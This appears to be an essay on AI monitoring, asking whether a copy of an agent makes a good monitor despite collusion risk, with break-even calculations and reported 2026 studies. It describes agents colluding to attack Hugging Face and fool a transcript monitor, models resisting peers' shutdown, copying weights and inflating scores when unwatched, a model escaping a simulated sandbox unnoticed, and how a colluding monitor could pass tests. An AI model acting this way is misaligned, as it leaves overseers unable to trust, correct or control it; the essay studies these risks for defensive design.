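More computation can still make a large difference. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, then gave the same model separate instructions to act as a strict examiner and list every error and gap. The model revised the proof and the examiner checked it again. The program accepted a proof only after it had passed five times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in both roles, the method solved five of the six 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.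 When each model instead picked the best of 32 attempts, the scores were between 21% and 38%. Written proofs suit this kind of review because they contain nearly everything a reader needs to check them. Huang and Yang didn't try an examiner from another model family, which might have found more errors or found them sooner.

Models sometimes miss errors that they know how to correct. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. On average, 14 open models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference. But Tsui had inserted these errors, and many were trivial. When Tsui instead took errors that the models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message, the models corrected only 4% to 11%. The models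 probably didn't know how to correct some of the rest.

Tools can supply knowledge that the weights lack. A copy that runs a program learns what a library function returns, even if its training data suggested otherwise. OpenAI's code reviewer and its code-writing model Codex are the same underlying model, trained for both tasks. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving GPT-5 access to the whole code repository and letting it run code made it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

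In the same report, 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, its own model, were followed by a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of known problems in Codex's code than in human code. OpenAI concluded that it was similarly effective on both. However, the known problems were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had pointed out and people had confirmed, so problems that both reviewers miss would not appear in the test.

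### A copy or a different model?

In two experiments from 2026, a copy of the author model and a different model reviewed the same work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* used 116 programming problems, and the reviewer returned a final program without running any code. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) used 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and the author model revised its answer once if the reviewer rejected it. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

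| Author | No review | Review by a copy | Review by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (programs) | 71.6 | 84.5 | 89.7 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (programs) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 (GPT-5.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (mathematics) | 52 | 58 | 64 (GPT-OSS-20B) |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failing programs, so it did not miss all its mistakes. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33. Claude and GPT-5.5 each repaired three of Claude's 10 failing programs, but GPT-5.5 also broke 13 that had worked. Claude's better results as a reviewer may therefore reflect its greater skill more than its difference from GPT-5.5.

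In the mathematics experiment, the copy caught more errors than the other model, GPT-OSS-20B. The copy rejected 85% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones, while GPT-OSS-20B rejected 56% and 2%. The difference between the two rates is 51 percentage points for the copy and 54 for GPT-OSS-20B, so they were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the copy was more likely to reject an answer. GPT-OSS-20B might have caught more errors if 16% of its reviews had not been unreadable, since Tanveer counted those as acceptances. The difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers, 58% against 64%, was not statistically significant.

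Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee a useful review. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten recent models reviewed pairs of programs written by the same ten models, with one right and one wrong program in each pair. Seven, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. No model judged both programs correctly in more than 19% of the pairs.

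When there is time for two reviews, it may help to have a copy do one and a different model do the other. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors and added reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude in separate sessions. Two Claude sessions shared about 52% of their findings, while a Claude session and a session with another model shared 37% to 46%.

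But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The 14-point gain also comes from one of the more favourable sets of runs. The errors were planted, and a second model might help more with mistakes Claude makes because it lacks knowledge.

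## Is a copy worth using as a monitor if it might collude?

A monitor that colludes notices a problem and deliberately reports that everything is fine, so making it more perceptive doesn't help. This is different from sharing the model's blind spots, because a monitor with blind spots still reports the problems it notices. The decision to use a copy therefore depends on how many more problems it can notice than a weaker monitor, and how likely it is to hide them.

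### What a copy can follow

An agent that maintains a company's software might make three changes over two days: it has a program read its settings from a file, lets other programs edit that file, and makes the password check one of the settings. Each change looks harmless, but together they let other programs switch the password check off. A weak monitor may approve all three, because catching the problem requires remembering the earlier changes and working out how they combine.

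An agent that can plan a harmful action can probably also spot it in a log, and so can its copy. This is the main argument for using a copy, rather than a weak trusted model, as the monitor.

The advantage comes from the copy's capability and has little to do with knowing the agent's style. A model from another company that was equally good at programming should find the security hole just as well, and a better one might beat the copy. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired more of GPT-5.5's failing programs than GPT-5.5 did.

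A copy might understand the shorthand in an agent's written reasoning better than an unrelated model would. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that reading it can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. But it can be hard to understand. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines a group of OpenAI agents that had attacked another company, and mentions passages of reasoning that the investigators couldn't fully interpret. Whether a copy would do better is a guess, and the experiments on self-recognition give little reason to think that models know much about their own writing habits.

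Clear reasoning also helps weak monitors catch up, because they can read plans they could never have worked out from the actions. But this help is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

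One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become still harder to monitor. A capable monitor is more valuable when an agent writes down less, because the monitor has to infer more from the agent's actions.

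A developer could use another company's best model as a similarly capable monitor, but might have to send confidential code and logs to that company. Other companies may not have a model as capable as the developer's strongest unreleased one.

### Why a copy might stay silent

Any aims a model has come largely from training and are stored in its weights. If training accidentally produces a model that tries to prevent developers from changing its behaviour, a copy will have the same aim, because making the copy a monitor changes its instructions but not its weights. When the monitor reads that the original model has disabled a tool used for retraining, it may approve the action because it serves their shared aim.

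Cutting off communication between the agent and its monitor doesn't rule out collusion. Two copies can reach the same decision separately because they run the same calculation on similar information. The agent can also predict its monitor's verdict by considering what it would do in the monitor's place.

Copies with the same weights also need an aim they can pursue together in order to collude. If a model's only goal is a high score on its current task, a copy writing code might cheat to get one, but a copy monitoring that code gets a high score by catching the cheating. Although the copies have the same disposition, their interests conflict, so the monitor has good reason to report what it sees.

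Some bad behaviour also comes from the agent's context rather than its weights. For example, a prompt injection may make an agent do something that a copy would refuse to do if it hadn't seen the hidden instructions. Using a copy as the monitor is incomplete protection, though, because a monitor that reads the agent's full log also reads those instructions.

Collusion also carries a risk for the monitor. If people later discover the harmful action, they will see that the monitor approved it and may retrain or replace the model. A copy that shares the agent's aims might therefore report a small offence to protect those aims.

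Reviewing in a new conversation can reduce a model's leniency towards its own work, but it does nothing about an aim in the weights.

### Does the monitor have to recognise itself?

Hiding the agent's name may not be enough to stop a monitor from colluding with its copy. Models are still unreliable at recognising their own text, so a monitor that isn't told the name may not know it is watching a copy, but it might collude anyway.

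However, the monitor may be able to identify the agent without examining its style. The monitor's instructions may name the agent, or the log may include tools and file names specific to one company's system. A model that has learned that developers often use their own models to monitor one another could then guess that the agent is a copy of itself.

Depending on the monitor's goal, it may also not matter whether the agent is a copy. If the monitor's goal is to get rid of a certain safeguard, it has a reason to approve any action that weakens that safeguard, even one taken by an unrelated model or a person. Whether the agent is a copy does matter if the monitor's goal is to help copies in particular.

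Self-recognition could still make collusion harder to detect. A colluding monitor that could recognize its copy's actions could pass a standard test by flagging actions from other sources, and still stay silent about its copy. Without that ability, it would have to approve some of the test cases, which would expose it, or flag some of its copy's actions.

### The break-even chance of collusion

Let h be the share of harmful actions that an honest copy catches, and t the share that a trusted monitor catches at the same false positive rate. Let c be the chance that the copy colludes, and assume that a colluding copy reports nothing. On average, the copy then catches (1 − c)h of the harmful actions, and it beats the trusted monitor if

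(1 − c)h > t, which means c < 1 − t/h

If an honest copy catches 95% of bad outputs, a colluding copy catches none, and a trusted monitor catches 75%, the copy is the better choice when the chance of collusion is below 1 − 0.75/0.95, or about 21%. The copy catches 85.5% on average if that chance is 10%, and 66.5% if it is 30%.

The break-even point depends heavily on how far the trusted monitor lags behind. The figures in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

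| Honest copy catches | Trusted monitor catches | Break-even chance of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 75% | 21% |
| 95% | 50% | 47% |
| 80% | 20% | 75% |

If agents improve while trusted monitors stay the same, the lower rows of the table will apply, and a copy will be worth using even at a considerable risk of collusion. In the last row, the copy is the better monitor even if it is more likely than not to collude.

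A colluding copy might also report some harmful actions to look honest. If it reports a share k of them, the break-even point rises to (h − t)/(h − k). With k at 30% and the original figures, that is 0.20/0.65, or about 31%. The higher break-even point is less reassuring than it sounds, because the copy would choose which actions to report and could omit the most harmful ones.

### Deliberate harm and honest mistakes

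This calculation has to use the chance of collusion given that the agent has done something harmful. That chance differs greatly between deliberate harm and honest mistakes. Suppose developers think there is a 5% chance that their model has aims they would reject. The overall chance that its copy colludes is then at most about 5%. If developers used this overall chance, the copy would look like the obvious choice, because 5% is well below the break-even point of 21%.

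But nearly all deliberate sabotage of developers' work comes from agents that do have such aims. When there is deliberate sabotage to catch, the 5% chance that the agent has them therefore rises to nearly 100%, and the copy shares them. If the copy then colludes 80% of the time, it catches only 0.2 × 95%, or 19%, of deliberate sabotage, while the trusted monitor still catches 75%.

The chance of collusion is close to zero for honest mistakes, since neither copy gains anything by hiding them. The catch rate h is more doubtful because copies share blind spots, so a rate measured on other authors' mistakes is probably too high.

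Developers usually want protection against both mistakes and deliberate harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes effective monitoring as detecting mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions, of which 990 are mistakes and 10 are deliberate. The table shows how many of these each monitor would miss on average.

| | Copy | Trusted monitor |
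|---|---|---|
| Mistakes missed (of 990) | 49.5 | 247.5 |
| Deliberate actions missed (of 10) | 8.1 | 2.5 |

The copy catches 94% of all harmful actions, compared with 75% for the trusted monitor, but these totals count mistakes and deliberate actions equally. The copy prevents 198 more mistakes but lets through 5.6 more deliberate actions, so the trusted monitor is the better choice if a deliberate action does more than about 35 times as much damage as a mistake (198/5.6). That is plausible if the mistakes are mostly bugs and a deliberate action could disable a company's security.

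The 75% and 95% detection rates are unlikely to hold for both kinds of harm. An agent that is trying to hide something will be harder to catch, and the trusted monitor's rate will probably fall further than the copy's because it is the weaker model. If an honest copy caught 80% of deliberate sabotage and the trusted monitor caught 40%, the copy would be the better monitor only if the chance of collusion were below 50%. The assumed 80% chance would still be too high, but 30% would be low enough.

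Repeated attempts favour the trusted monitor over the copy. If the trusted monitor's misses are independent, it has a 94% chance of catching at least one of two attempts and a 98% chance of catching at least one of three. A copy that colludes because of its aims is likely to do so every time, so further attempts don't improve its chance of catching one. With the original figures, the break-even point falls from 21% for one attempt to 6% for two and less than 2% for three. This effect disappears if the trusted monitor's misses are not independent, for example because the agent has found a kind of action that the monitor always misses.

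### Evidence from agents that worked together

This calculation does not estimate how likely a copy with unwanted aims is to collude. Two findings from 2026 are relevant, though neither measures that likelihood directly.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

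Most of the activity came from copies of one model, which Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, identifies as an internal OpenAI model. Greenblatt estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%. OpenAI also attributes much of the activity to an internal research model. But agents running the two models took part in the same attack, so cooperation did not require identical weights.

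According to the version of the report published by its co-author's organisation, Redwood Research (2026), more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

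That 90% isn't the chance that a copy colludes. The 533 agents had all found the board, and many had come looking for a way to cheat because their own task was impossible. They also stood to gain from a method that worked for everyone. A monitor has a different task and may get nothing from the agent's success. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, while a monitor might have to decide whether to collude without exchanging any.

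Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gathered information for the group, which counts against the hope that each copy will care only about its own score. But the sacrifice may have been small, because the agents recruiting them often chose ones with little budget left, and in one case argued that the agent had no score to lose.

The agents also expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they worked on ways to fool it rather than relying on it to overlook the cheating. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so a monitor with the same dispositions might tolerate cheating on a test but still report an attempt to deceive its developers.

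*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested models in a role closer to a monitor's. All of them, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. They introduced errors into their answers, changed settings to prevent a shutdown and copied the other model's weights elsewhere.

Fortune (2026) reports that some models acting as critics inflated the scores of weaker models to keep them above the shutdown threshold. In some cases, the critic appeared to grade accurately when it thought people were watching and changed the scores when it didn't. If a monitor did the same, its developers' tests would overstate how well it works in later use.

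Protecting an agent from shutdown is different from approving its harmful actions, but a monitor might approve them if it believes that a report would lead developers to shut the agent down or retrain it. Finding the protective behaviour in every model also doesn't establish how often a typical monitor would show it, and the break-even calculation requires that rate.

Whether a different model would be a better monitor than a copy depends partly on why models protect each other. According to Fortune, the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way people protect one another, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If the aversion is general, an equally capable model from another company could also be lenient, and replacing the copy would not solve the problem. Replacing it would help more if models favour their own copies.

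To study collusion in *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) had to train it into models that did not otherwise show it. They found that correcting one kind of collusion reduced other kinds but did not eliminate them.

### Using both monitors

A developer that can't estimate the chance of collusion could run both the copy and a trusted monitor, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. If the copy is honest and the two monitors' misses are independent, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.25 of harmful actions and catches about 99%. If their misses overlap, an honest copy and the trusted monitor together catch between 95% and 99%. If the copy colludes, the trusted monitor still catches 75%.

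Two monitors raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, together they flag up to 2%. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would have up to 2,000 false alarms to investigate instead of 1,000, and tired reviewers might start to dismiss real alarms.

A fairer comparison keeps the total false alarm rate at 1% by raising both monitors' alarm thresholds. Suppose each now flags 0.5% of harmless actions, and the catch rates fall from 95% to 92% for an honest copy and from 75% to 65% for the trusted monitor. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 97% when the copy is honest and 65% when it colludes. On average, the pair beats the trusted monitor alone if the chance of collusion is below about 69%, compared with 21% for the copy alone. The pair also catches more than the copy alone, whether or not the copy colludes.

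Developers who think collusion is very likely given deliberate sabotage should still hesitate to use a copy. If the chance of collusion is 80%, the pair catches about 71% of sabotage, slightly less than the trusted monitor would catch alone with the same number of false alarms, because the copy uses half of the false alarms and catches little of the sabotage. Developers could give the trusted monitor a larger share of the false alarms, but the pair would then miss more honest mistakes.

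Investigating only when both monitors raise an alarm would reduce false alarms, but a colluding copy could then block any investigation by saying nothing.

Running both monitors also provides evidence about whether the copy is colluding. Suppose the trusted monitor flags an action that the copy approved, and people confirm that it was deliberate sabotage. With the original figures, an honest copy would approve such an action at most about 5% of the time, provided its misses are independent of the trusted monitor's. A fully colluding copy would always approve it. One such case therefore multiplies the odds of collusion by about 20. If developers had put the chance of collusion on such an action at 5%, they would raise it to about 51%. They would learn nothing from sabotage that both monitors let through.

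### What developers do

Using models as monitors is already routine. METR (2026) reported in January that AI companies, outside organisations and governments use them to monitor AI systems during training, testing and ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. Frontier agents are among the most capable available, so this practice is closer to using a copy than to using a weak trusted model.

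Many monitors are related to the agents they watch. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally, and developers often build them from their own internal models. Such a monitor could be an exact copy of the agent, a version fine-tuned for monitoring, or a smaller model from the same family. An exact copy is the most likely to share the agent's aims, and a smaller model is the most likely to miss a complicated action. OpenAI's code reviewer for Codex is a clear example of a copy, though its main job is to find bugs.

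The amount of material leaves few alternatives. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text METR could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR spent about $400,000 in OpenAI credits, so OpenAI models probably did much of the reading. METR called the agents it relied on "often-unreliable". Hall and Thompson ask how the investigators could know that their AI was telling the truth about the agents it was investigating.

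AISI's December 2026 tests suggest that more capability may not fix every gap in monitoring. In one test, models tried to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected environment, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them.

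The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which suggests that complexity was not why it missed others. Long sequences of actions may give a monitor more chances to notice something. If so, a copy's greater ability to follow complicated plans would matter less than its ability to see the problem with a short, ordinary-looking action. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

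monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and check several claims about monitoring separately. One claim is that the monitors are capable of detecting an agent that is operating without permission, and another is that the monitors can be trusted. A high catch rate in tests supports the claim about capability, but a colluding copy that behaved well during tests would have the same catch rate. Models may often suspect a test, too. In a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.
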